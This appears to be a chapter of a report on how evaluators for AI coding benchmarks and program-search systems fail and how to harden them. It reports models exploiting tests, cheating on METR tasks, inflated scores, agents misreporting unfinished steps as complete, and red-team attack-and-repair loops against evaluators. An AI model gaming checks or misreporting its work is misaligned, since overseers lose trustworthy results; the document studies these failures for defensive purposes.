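OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but soon had to withdraw that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to the tasks' origin in real software projects, which leaves some too strict and others vague or misleading. A forum post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, by someone who independently audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Either estimate is large enough to affect comparisons between strong models.

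People are slower to notice tests that reject correct work than tests that an agent exploits. A speed-up of 493 times attracts attention, but a rejected repair looks like an ordinary failure by the agent. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified only after progress had slowed to six percentage points in six months. In a search, the damage is also hard to see afterwards, because no later candidates are built from the good ones that the tests rejected.

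### What makes an industrial score dependable

A score is more dependable when it measures something close to what users care about. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up calculations on encrypted data. They timed each candidate on real TPUs and scored the time for a complete operation, because faster routines often don't make the whole operation faster.

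In one case, the main routine's running time fell from 9.4 to 3.5 milliseconds and the complete operation's from 10 to 4, making the operation 2.5 times faster. The operation sped up almost as much as the routine only because the routine took up most of the time. If the routine had taken half of the original 10 milliseconds, the same improvement would have made the operation just 1.5 times faster. The figures come from the team itself, most of whose members work for Google.

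Candidates also need to be tested on the range of inputs they will receive in use. The largest gain in that operation came from removing a conversion between number formats. This is safe because the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, which the remaining format represents exactly. That format cannot represent 257 exactly, so the same change could give wrong answers in a program with larger numbers. The tests used random inputs, and a programmer reviews the winning code before adding it to the library, which provides some protection against such a mistake.

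A simulator with realistic workloads can still leave out something important. In one project in *Barbarians at the Gate*, OpenEvolve reordered database transactions, cutting total running time by 34% compared with an established method. The simulator assumed that every operation takes the same time. In a real database, reading from memory is far faster than reading from disk, so the saving could be larger or smaller.

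A live trial can reveal such differences only if it is large enough. Suppose a data centre's usable capacity varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting Google's improvement of 0.7 points at three standard errors would then take about 900 days of data under each rule. A company with one data centre would need about five years to collect that much data, while a company with 100 data centres under each rule would need nine days.

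The trial also has to measure more than the quantity the search improved. Google DeepMind reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had cut "write amplification" in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of data written to storage to data the user asked to save. Such databases can often reduce it by reorganising their files less frequently, but this tends to slow down reading or take up more space. The announcement gives no figures for reading speed or space, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 20% is a net gain.

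## Closing loopholes and checking the winners

A flaw in an evaluator does the least harm when people find it before the search starts. During the search, a second check can stop suspected exploits from being used to generate new candidates. Afterwards, people can test the few winners far more thoroughly than they could test every candidate. All of these defences can also reject legitimate solutions.

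### Exact numbers and worst cases

Computers usually store a number to about 16 significant digits, and a search can exploit the rounding. In that format 10^16 + 1 equals 10^16, so an evaluator that tests two numbers for equality can accept a pair that differs by 1. Exact arithmetic on whole numbers or fractions removes the problem.

Many shapes involve square roots or sines, which rarely have an exact decimal form. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with a range that certainly contains it. Suppose the centres of two circles must be at least 2 apart. If the distance lies between 2.0001 and 2.0003, the arrangement passes. If the range is 1.9999 to 2.0001, the circles might be too close, so the evaluator has to reject the arrangement. Circles that touch exactly are legal but fail this test, so a user may have to shrink them slightly and accept a lower score.

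The ranges can also be too wide. For x between 0 and 1, x − x² is never negative, but interval arithmetic bounds x and x² separately and returns a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the interval for x into ten equal parts raises the lower end to −0.1 but takes ten times as much computation.

An evaluator can use worst-case bounds to check conditions that must hold between the points it samples. The earlier example, −sin²(10πx), is zero at all eleven sampled points, and its slope never exceeds 10π, or about 31.4. Between points 0.1 apart, it could therefore fall by up to 31.4 × 0.05 ≈ 1.57. An evaluator that allows for this fall rejects the function. For another function with the same slope limit, 80 evenly spaced points are enough to prove that it stays positive if its value is at least 0.2 at each of them. A smooth function that touches zero never passes, however many points the evaluator uses.

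### Keeping candidates away from the evaluator

Careful arithmetic does not help if a candidate program can alter the evaluator or read its answers. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks that AI agents solve by typing commands into a computer. They told three strong models to pass the tests without doing the work, and the models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how many evaluators are weak, not how often agents cheat without being asked.

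The first defence is to run the evaluator in a separate environment that receives only the files the agent was supposed to produce. The evaluator in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a set of long programming tasks, also rebuilds each program from its source code. For speed tests, it generates inputs at grading time and uses separate inputs to check correctness and measure speed. An early version measured a 194-fold speed-up for one encryption routine, compared with 38-fold for the reference solution. The gain depended on repeated inputs, so the evaluator now changes the inputs on every timed call.

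Google Cloud also advises AlphaEvolve users to keep the scoring code in a file that the LLM cannot see, but people who test the evaluator should see all of it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing evaluators (running them on large numbers of generated inputs) before any training starts. It also recommends reporting how much the evaluator accepts overall alongside its false acceptances, because an evaluator that rejects everything makes no false acceptances.

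### Automated attack and repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues automated the search for flaws. After separating the evaluator, their system repeats this cycle up to 15 times:

1. An agent that can read the evaluator's code makes up to three attempts to get full marks without doing the task.
2. A judge model decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
3. If it was an exploit, a second agent, the fixer, studies it and proposes a change to the evaluator or to the list of files it receives.
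4. The system tests the change on honest work. If the change fails, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again.
5. The next round attacks the repaired version.

Step 4 checks the repair in three ways. A reviewer checks that the repair has not weakened the tests or changed what counts as finishing the task. The system then reruns its saved honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a new agent has to solve the task from the original instructions without seeing the evaluator. In one case, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the new agent's honest program failed because it needed a file that the repair had excluded. The fixer restored the file and kept the rest of the repair.

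The weaker model GPT-5.6 Luna did the attacking and fixing. The table shows how the stronger Claude Opus 5 then did on 102 tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench, as a share of its attempts:

| Evaluator | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks without help | Attacks with published tricks | Attacks with sight of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
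| Separated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Repaired without step 4 | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Separation defeated most of the published tricks but barely affected an attacker that could read the evaluator. Repairs helped against that attacker, and also lowered the rate to 49.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 40.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping step 4 blocked a few more attacks but lost a fifth of all honest attempts.

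If each attempt had an independent 63.1% chance of success, three attempts would break about 95% of the tasks. Opus 5 broke only 71.6% in three attempts, so the remaining flaws cluster in certain tasks. On the tasks it broke at least once, 88% of its attempts succeeded. A search that tries thousands of candidates might still find flaws in the other tasks that three attempts missed.

The repetition matters, but the attacker's access to the evaluator matters more. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made a single repair under similar checks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of attacks when it could see the evaluator. When the agent in step 1 could not read the evaluator, the final attack success rate was 91.2%. The full process cost about $1.45 per task in recorded model fees.

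The method needs honest solutions to test its repairs, so all 102 tasks were ones the weaker model could solve. The results are therefore weak evidence for tasks that only stronger agents can solve. Honest attempts also fared worse on 155 automatically generated tasks than the table suggests, with Gemini's pass rate on them falling from 92.5% to 84.5% after the repairs. The team has not yet tried the repaired evaluators in training.

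### Removing suspected exploits during the search

Vesper, a program-writing system like AlphaEvolve, inspects candidates during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits cannot become parents. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested Vesper on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square with sides of 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

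The team ran each setting twice, with the same budget of LLM tokens (the units in which providers measure text):

| Model writing the programs | Could consult past results | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
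| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' table, the stronger model's scores with the check are equal to or lower than those without it, although they write that the check improved its results. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the check used part of the budget. In the first row, Vesper produced 338 programs with the check and 452 without it.

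The unchecked runs with the stronger model produced scores above ten billion, which the team removed afterwards by discarding every score above 3. That limit is sound because the circles' total area is at most 1, so their radii can add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. Such a limit takes one line of code and could have been in the evaluator from the start. It would not catch an exploit that scored 2.7, but the second agent might.

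Nobody measured how often the second agent was wrong. It ran on the smaller model, so it may have missed subtle exploits and flagged some legitimate programs. The zeros in the table are fairly credible, since the smaller model's unchecked runs never produced an impossible score. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often, but results from two models on one problem are weak evidence for a general rule.

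Estimating such errors requires auditing a sample of programs with a more reliable method. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows why the search's own scores can't replace an audit. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which a verifier's decisions are the reward. In the paper's small-scale experiments, the share of accepted answers rose while the share of correct ones eventually fell. The same training record was compatible with very different changes in correctness. Fewer exploits remained at the end when audits covered more of them at the start.

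### Testing the winners

Google Cloud advises users to validate the winners on held-out data after the search. *Multi-step SWE* gives an example of an error this can catch. An agent's program for laying out web pages passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered such layouts, compared with 22 hidden tests.

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for checking its work. When agents in these tasks reported that a step was complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step still failed 57% of the time, only slightly below the 65% failure rate for all steps.

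Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which make a simulation repeat the same "random" events for every candidate. This makes scores comparable, but the search can adapt to those particular events, so it makes sense to test the winners with new seeds. Two of the guide's other warning signs can have legitimate causes. A program that gives different outputs for the same input may be a search routine, since these often make random choices. An evaluation that finishes within microseconds may mean that the program contains a stored answer, or that it uses a formula.

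Repeating the whole search tests whether the method is reliable. In *Multi-step SWE*, Gemini 4 Argon solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 10.1% of its attempts succeeded. The higher figure is relevant to someone who needs one working program and can use the best of four attempts, while the lower figure indicates how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

### Formal proof

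A formal proof is the strictest check available. In Lean, the proof is code, and a small core program confirms that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. The check does not rely on sampling or allow for rounding error. It also gives no credit for a proof that is nearly right, so it works better as a final check than as the score that guides a search.

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaProof to turn Deep Think's proof about a Kakeya set into Lean code. Before that step, they compared Deep Think's formulas for the sizes of AlphaEvolve's sets with the actual sizes for several primes. For the three-dimensional construction, the formula p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 gives 53 for p = 5, which matches a direct count of the points. Such checks don't prove a formula, but they catch many mistakes with little effort.

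AlphaProof succeeded only because the proof was fairly elementary, though long, and Lean's library already contained everything required. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the counts. The mathematicians checked the four- and five-dimensional proofs by hand. On closer inspection, they found that most of AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set matched a published construction.

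As Erdős problem 75 showed, a correct proof can answer a question that nobody meant to ask. Translating a question into Lean can add mistakes. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose someone asks for two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. Lean will accept a = 3 and b = 5 as a solution to a careless formal version. Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended question.

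Most goals have no formal statement. A programmer can prove that a routine sorts every list correctly, but nobody can prove in Lean that a drug is safe or a chart is clear. At best, one can prove something about a model. For example, a schedule might provably meet every deadline if setup always takes 15 minutes, but the proof does not cover a day when setup takes 20.

### How to count an exploit

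Once people have found an exploit, they still have to decide how it affects the score. This decision can matter more than anything else in the evaluation. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated:

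| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – |

*OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

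Suppose, for example, that a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It cheats in five, succeeds in three of the others and fails in two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the cheating attempts are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The task is beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

Counting exploits as failures suits a user who wants to know how often the model solves tasks without cheating. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task. Discarding those attempts would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting exploits as successes mainly measures how easy the tests are to pass.

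Repeating the affected tasks under stricter instructions, as in *PERFOPT-Bench*, gives better evidence of ability than any of these rules. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. These should help measure strong models, but METR still has to choose how to count cheating.

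In a search, an exploit should count as a failure, because the user wants a good candidate and does not need to know what the generator could have done.

### False acceptances and false rejections

How strict an evaluator should be depends largely on who checks its results. Suppose a search produces 10 real discoveries and 100 exploits, all with similar scores. A strict evaluator accepts 5 of the discoveries and 1 exploit, and a lenient one accepts 9 discoveries and 10 exploits. If the user picks one accepted candidate at random and uses it unchecked, it is a real discovery 83% of the time with the strict evaluator and 47% with the lenient one. If an expert examines every accepted candidate, the lenient evaluator yields four more discoveries, but the expert has to inspect 13 more candidates.

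The case for strictness is stronger in an evolutionary search, because every accepted exploit can become a parent. A user can recover some of the lost discoveries by storing rejected high scorers for an expert to examine later, without using them as parents.

Training on a lenient verifier can also do lasting damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on weakened verifiers while an exact verifier scored every output. In every repetition with one of the weakened verifiers, the model did worse on the exact measure than a model trained on exact rewards, and the difference was significant in most repetitions.

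The harm from false acceptances depends on more than their rate. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) kept the rate fixed and varied how many questions shared an accepted wrong answer. Sharing suppressed reward hacking in some cases and amplified it in others. Real collections of tasks usually contain both kinds of error. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) found both in a set of unfiltered training tasks, and a model trained on a random sample of those tasks did worse on average than the team's own model. The comparison cannot show which kind of error did more damage.

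False rejections are easier to tolerate when they are random. If an evaluator rejects half of all good candidates by chance, a longer search makes up for the loss, but more searching does not help if the evaluator always rejects a certain kind of candidate. A search for Kakeya sets that accepted only results with a Lean proof from AlphaProof would have rejected the four-dimensional construction every time, although the mathematicians checked its proof and found it correct.

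## Changing the evaluator while the search is under way

Audits and formal proofs help people who already know what they want, but many users start with a rough idea and work out the rest when they see what the search returns. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, one remedy for an incomplete score is to revise it as the search proceeds. People can revise the score by hand, or a program can replace the evaluator under rules that people set beforehand.

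### Learning what to ask for

Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians, all faculty members or senior researchers in the US and Europe, who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose themselves. Each had a 45-minute introduction and, three or four weeks later, an interview of up to an hour. The team also analysed a shared discussion channel and the logs of more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 per participant.

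The study's central idea is "intentmaking", the process of discovering and refining what one wants by working with an AI system. One participant spent little time thinking about the goal beforehand because it seemed easier to see the system's guess and then correct it. Another participant's log for a single problem begins with short experiments and ends with runs lasting several days.

The team designed AlphaEvolve's interface for this way of working. An assistant turns a short description into the three inputs AlphaEvolve needs. The user can then run the initial program and the evaluator briefly and look at the scores and pictures before starting a full search. During this trial, a critique agent, a language model with a list of known loopholes, inspects the setup.

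A trial run tests the evaluator only on the starting program, so it can't reveal exploits that the search has not yet produced, such as the list that defined its own length. Participants relied heavily on trial runs, but when an exploit turned up in a full experiment, they had to change the setup and start again.

### Partial credit for hyperplanes

In one exchange, a participant was trying to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and the equivalent in higher dimensions. A member of the team thought the score was too sparse, because it didn't show AlphaEvolve whether a new idea was any closer to using one fewer hyperplane.

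The participant asked for partial scores, so that a set of six hyperplanes that was nearly a set of five might score 5.1. The natural partial score was the number of edges a set cuts, but the participant warned that cutting 99% of the edges is very different from cutting them all. The team member suggested a high penalty for each missed edge.

Suppose the score is the number of hyperplanes plus w for each missed edge, and lower is better:

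| Set of hyperplanes | w = 0.1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Six, no edges missed | 6 | 6 |
| Five, three edges missed | 5.3 | 11 |
| Five, one edge missed | 5.1 | 7 |
| Five, no edges missed | 5 | 5 |

An incomplete set of five ranks above the complete set of six under the low penalty, but below it under the high one. The high penalty still ranks a set missing one edge above a set missing three. Like reward shaping, this gives credit for progress, but it helps only if the database keeps some of the incomplete sets as parents.

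The score changed during this conversation but the participant's goal didn't, so the example shows someone learning how to score a goal rather than what the goal is. The interviews give some support to the stronger claim that participants changed the goal itself, but the study doesn't report how often this happened or whether the new penalty led to a better set.

The study had a small sample of eleven people, and the developers were studying their own system. Novikov and Vũ, who are listed first on the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, also co-wrote this study, and participants could ask the development team for help. The study had no control group working without the new interface. Participants have published several papers based on their results, but they might have reached the same results without trial runs or a critique agent. They also had no strict limit on computing costs. People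 with small budgets might revise less, or they might depend even more on cheap trials.

### A written score as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a way for a system to allow for mistakes in a score that nobody has revised yet. It treats the written score as evidence about the goal in the situations its author had in mind. In symbols,

P(goal | score, M) ∝ P(score | goal, M) × P(goal),

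where M is the environment the author was thinking of. The first factor on the right is large if following the written score in M gives good results by the standards of that goal.

Suppose someone writes a score for a delivery robot from a map of roads and grass. The score assigns a penalty of 1 to each road square and 3 to each grass square. The robot later works in a town with a pond. The score lists no penalty for water, so a robot that applies the score literally treats the penalty as zero.

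Under inverse reward design, the robot assigns probabilities to several possible goals. A goal that rewards grass more than roads becomes improbable, because following the written score on the author's map would have achieved it poorly. But if that map has no water, the score works equally well there whether a square of water is harmless or carries a penalty of 20, so both possibilities keep the probabilities they had before.

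The robot can now take a road of 8 squares, which costs 8, or a shortcut over 2 road squares and 2 water squares. The shortcut costs 2 if water is harmless and 42 if it isn't. With a 90% chance that water is harmless, the shortcut costs 6 on average, so a robot that minimises the average cost still takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the method with cautious planning, which gives extra weight to the worst plausible goals and so keeps the robot on the road.

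This caution suits a robot better than a search for discoveries. The evaluator's author often didn't anticipate a new mathematical construction or an unusual gait, so a cautious search could reject the results people most want. Asking the user about such a candidate would avoid this, but it would take up the user's time. Someone also has to list the possible goals, and the method can't account for any that are left out.

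### Evaluators that evolve with the agents

Janus replaces its surrogates during a search and can test them against real measurements, but no such measurement exists for the quality of a research paper. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents and their evaluators evolve together. The system is named partly after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It is also named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement, but the new system relies on tests instead of proofs.

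Each candidate is a folder of code. It contains an agent that does a task, an evaluator that judges such work, and a meta-agent that edits the folder. If the task is programming, the evaluator is a code reviewer. The search works as follows:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which judges every agent's work until the next checkpoint.
2. Meta-agents edit existing candidates to make new ones, and the system scores the new agents. If the task has automatic tests, those results count as well.
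3. The system also tests the candidates' own evaluators on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as changes to a program that passed or failed its tests.
4. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best record on the fixed examples takes over. In a tie, the old one stays.
5. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the candidates and all other scores, and rescores an old candidate only when the search returns to it.

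Step 4 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, where S and F are the numbers of right and wrong answers. An evaluator with 9 right answers out of 10 gets about 0.64, and one with 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73. The second therefore ranks higher, although its share of right answers is lower. This gives some protection against the optimiser's curse. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every estimate is within η of an evaluator's true score on the fixed examples, a replacement is at most 2η worse than its predecessor.

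Step 5 is necessary because the old and new scores mean different things. Suppose one program passed 18 of 20 reviews under a lenient reviewer, and another passed 12 of 20 under a strict one. The strict reviewer would have passed the first program only 8 times. A search that kept both records would rank the worse program higher. Rescoring everything often would take many extra reviews, so the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. This keeps the total number of rescored records to at most twice the number of evaluations.

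### Results and ablations

The comparison system used the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator:

| Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, programming tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, programming tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs, average score out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

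Each figure comes from one search. The difference is 23 solved tasks against 21 on the final DeepSWE test, which had only 28 tasks, and 119 against 116 on Polyglot, so both differences could be due to chance.

It is also doubtful that better reviewing produced the DeepSWE gain. The search used a series of code reviewers, and each one before the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches (proposed changes to a program) it saw. The winning program appeared well before the last reviewer took over, so the reviewers could have given little guidance in finding it. The gain may have come from work on the reviewer that also improved the programming agent, since 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that the two shared or changed both of them.

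The gain in paper writing is much larger, and most of it remains when the searches use similar resources (38.8% acceptance). One of the four reviewers had evolved in the same search as the writer. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%, so it does not explain the gain. But no person read the papers, and the automated reviewers differed greatly, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another accepting 5%.

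For proofs, the co-evolved grader matters more. The evolved prover seems to beat an older, human-designed system for olympiad problems, by 4.33 to 4.07. Without the grader that evolved alongside it, the prover scores 4.03 and the human-designed system scores 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. When they never replaced the paper reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. That reviewer matched the human decisions on 78% of the fixed examples, compared with 91% to 95% in the runs with replacement. These accuracies are probably somewhat too high, since the reviewers were selected using the same examples.

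Keeping the old scores made no clear difference to the reviewer's accuracy, given the wide margins of error, but it did make replacing the reviewer less effective. The candidates' ranking hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new rankings.

A second set of ablations used proofs. The "adversarial pool" in the table contains work that an earlier evaluator accepted, and later evaluators get credit for rejecting it.

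| Version | Prover's score out of 7 | Grader's agreement with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.60 | 67.3% |
| No adversarial pool | 3.14 | 58.8% |
| No replacement of evaluators | 2.64 | 56.0% |
| Standard search with a fixed evaluator | 3.05 | 65.7% |

The full system comes first in both columns, but the 95% intervals overlap heavily. They extend about one point either side of the prover's scores and about ten percentage points either side of the grader's. The standard search also produced a grader almost as good as the full system's.

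### Credit for rejecting papers

The adversarial pool was a response to a bias. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. With the pool, a reviewer's score is

½ × accuracy on accepted papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected,

where the first two terms use human-written papers with known decisions. Suppose one reviewer is right about 80% of both kinds and rejects 40% of the pool. It scores 0.70. A harsher one is right about 70% of the accepted papers and 90% of the rejected ones, and rejects 80% of the pool. It scores 0.775, although its average accuracy on human-written papers is the same.

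The search selected a harsher reviewer, which accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the evolved writers. This reviewer was 80% accurate on the human-written papers, compared with 88% for the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally stringent on AI and human work. Equal acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were. The formula also penalises a reviewer for accepting any paper in the pool, even a good one.

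### Past winners as opponents

In a competitive game, an evaluator can become harder without anyone labelling examples. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a maritime game of capture the flag between two teams of three. Their system, FAMOU, adds each new champion to the pool of opponents that later programs play against. It also doubles the weight of whichever opponent the champion does worst against.

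Keeping the old champions as opponents prevents the search from cycling through the same strategies. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who only has to beat the latest champion can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without improving.

The table shows the share of games won by programs from three systems that used the same language model. Each figure is an average over three runs.

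| System | Five opponents used in the search | Five unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better than FAMOU's against familiar opponents and far worse against new ones, which looks like overfitting to a fixed evaluator. But FAMOU also used more computation and scored its leading programs more accurately, which may also explain the difference. Scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so FAMOU retested its leading programs over 20 games.

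The ablations can't separate these causes. Removing the new opponents lowered a combined score from 0.521 to 0.450, which was not a significant drop. Removing only the longer tests lowered it to 0.385, but removing the longer tests, the new opponents and the extra weights together lowered it only to 0.432. Li and colleagues ran each version once, so noise may explain why removing all three did less harm than removing the longer tests alone. Better evidence for the whole system comes from an international competition, where its program came first in the round on real hardware and third in simulation.

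The opponent can also be a program that writes test problems. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved solvers for routing and packing problems alongside generators of such problems. The solvers evolve to reduce the gap between their results and a reference solution, while the generators evolve to produce valid problems that increase it. Both sides keep their earlier programs, and each new program has to do well against a weighted mixture of the other side's programs.

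On public travelling-salesman problems with up to 200 cities, the full system had an average gap of 0.21%, compared with 0.77% for the same search with a fixed source of problems. Above 1,000 cities, the gaps were 3.00% and 4.20%. A version that kept only the latest solver and generator did better than the search with a fixed source but worse than the full system. The full system still did better when both methods had the same running time.

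A generator can exploit errors in the reference. For some packing problems the exact answer is unknown, so Ke and colleagues use a lower bound on the number of bins. If the bound is 10 and the true minimum is 11, even a perfect solver has a gap of 10%. They mention only that such approximations add noise, but a generator rewarded for large gaps might also learn to produce problems with poor bounds.

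### Comparing scores across a change

Once an evaluator changes, a rising or falling score no longer shows whether the candidates have improved. Suppose a capture-the-flag program wins 90% of its games against four opponents and 30% against a fifth. If all five count equally, its score is 78%. Doubling the fifth opponent's share of the total weight, from 20% to 40%, lowers the score to 66%, although the program plays as it did before.

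The same problem arises when people revise a score by hand. Participants in the AlphaEvolve study had trouble telling their many slightly different experiments apart, and one asked for a tree showing what had changed between them. Rescoring the old top candidates with the new evaluator lets people compare them directly with new ones, but it can't show which evaluator is better.

Detecting gradual drift requires a check from outside the sequence of evaluators. Suppose each new evaluator gives yes-or-no verdicts and disagrees with its predecessor on a random 5% of cases. After ten replacements, the latest evaluator agrees with the first on only about 67% of cases, even though each replacement looked safe. Testing every new evaluator on the same labelled examples would reveal the drift.

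The examples also have to resemble the work the evaluator will judge. In the DeepSWE search, the cautious estimate of the reviewer's accuracy rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but those reviewers accepted most of the failing patches the search produced.

### What people still have to decide

Replacing the evaluator automatically can save a great deal of human effort. In the DeepSWE search, 114 labelled patches determined which reviewers took over, and those reviewers then gave about 2,300 verdicts. No team could have experts review every candidate at that rate for long.

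The remaining decisions affect the whole search. Iacob and colleagues chose the labelled examples and decided to credit later reviewers for rejecting papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. Li and colleagues chose how much a wide winning margin should count. In the AlphaEvolve study, the mathematicians had to judge for themselves whether a result was what they wanted, because they had no other record of the goal to compare it with.

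Fixed examples also preserve the mistakes of the people who labelled them. The evolved paper reviewers were scored on how well they matched past decisions to accept or reject, but in the NeurIPS experiments two committees often disagreed about the same paper. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good set of examples limits an evaluator to the judgements in that set. If the original reviewers tended to reject a certain kind of good paper, an evolved reviewer would get a higher score for rejecting it too.
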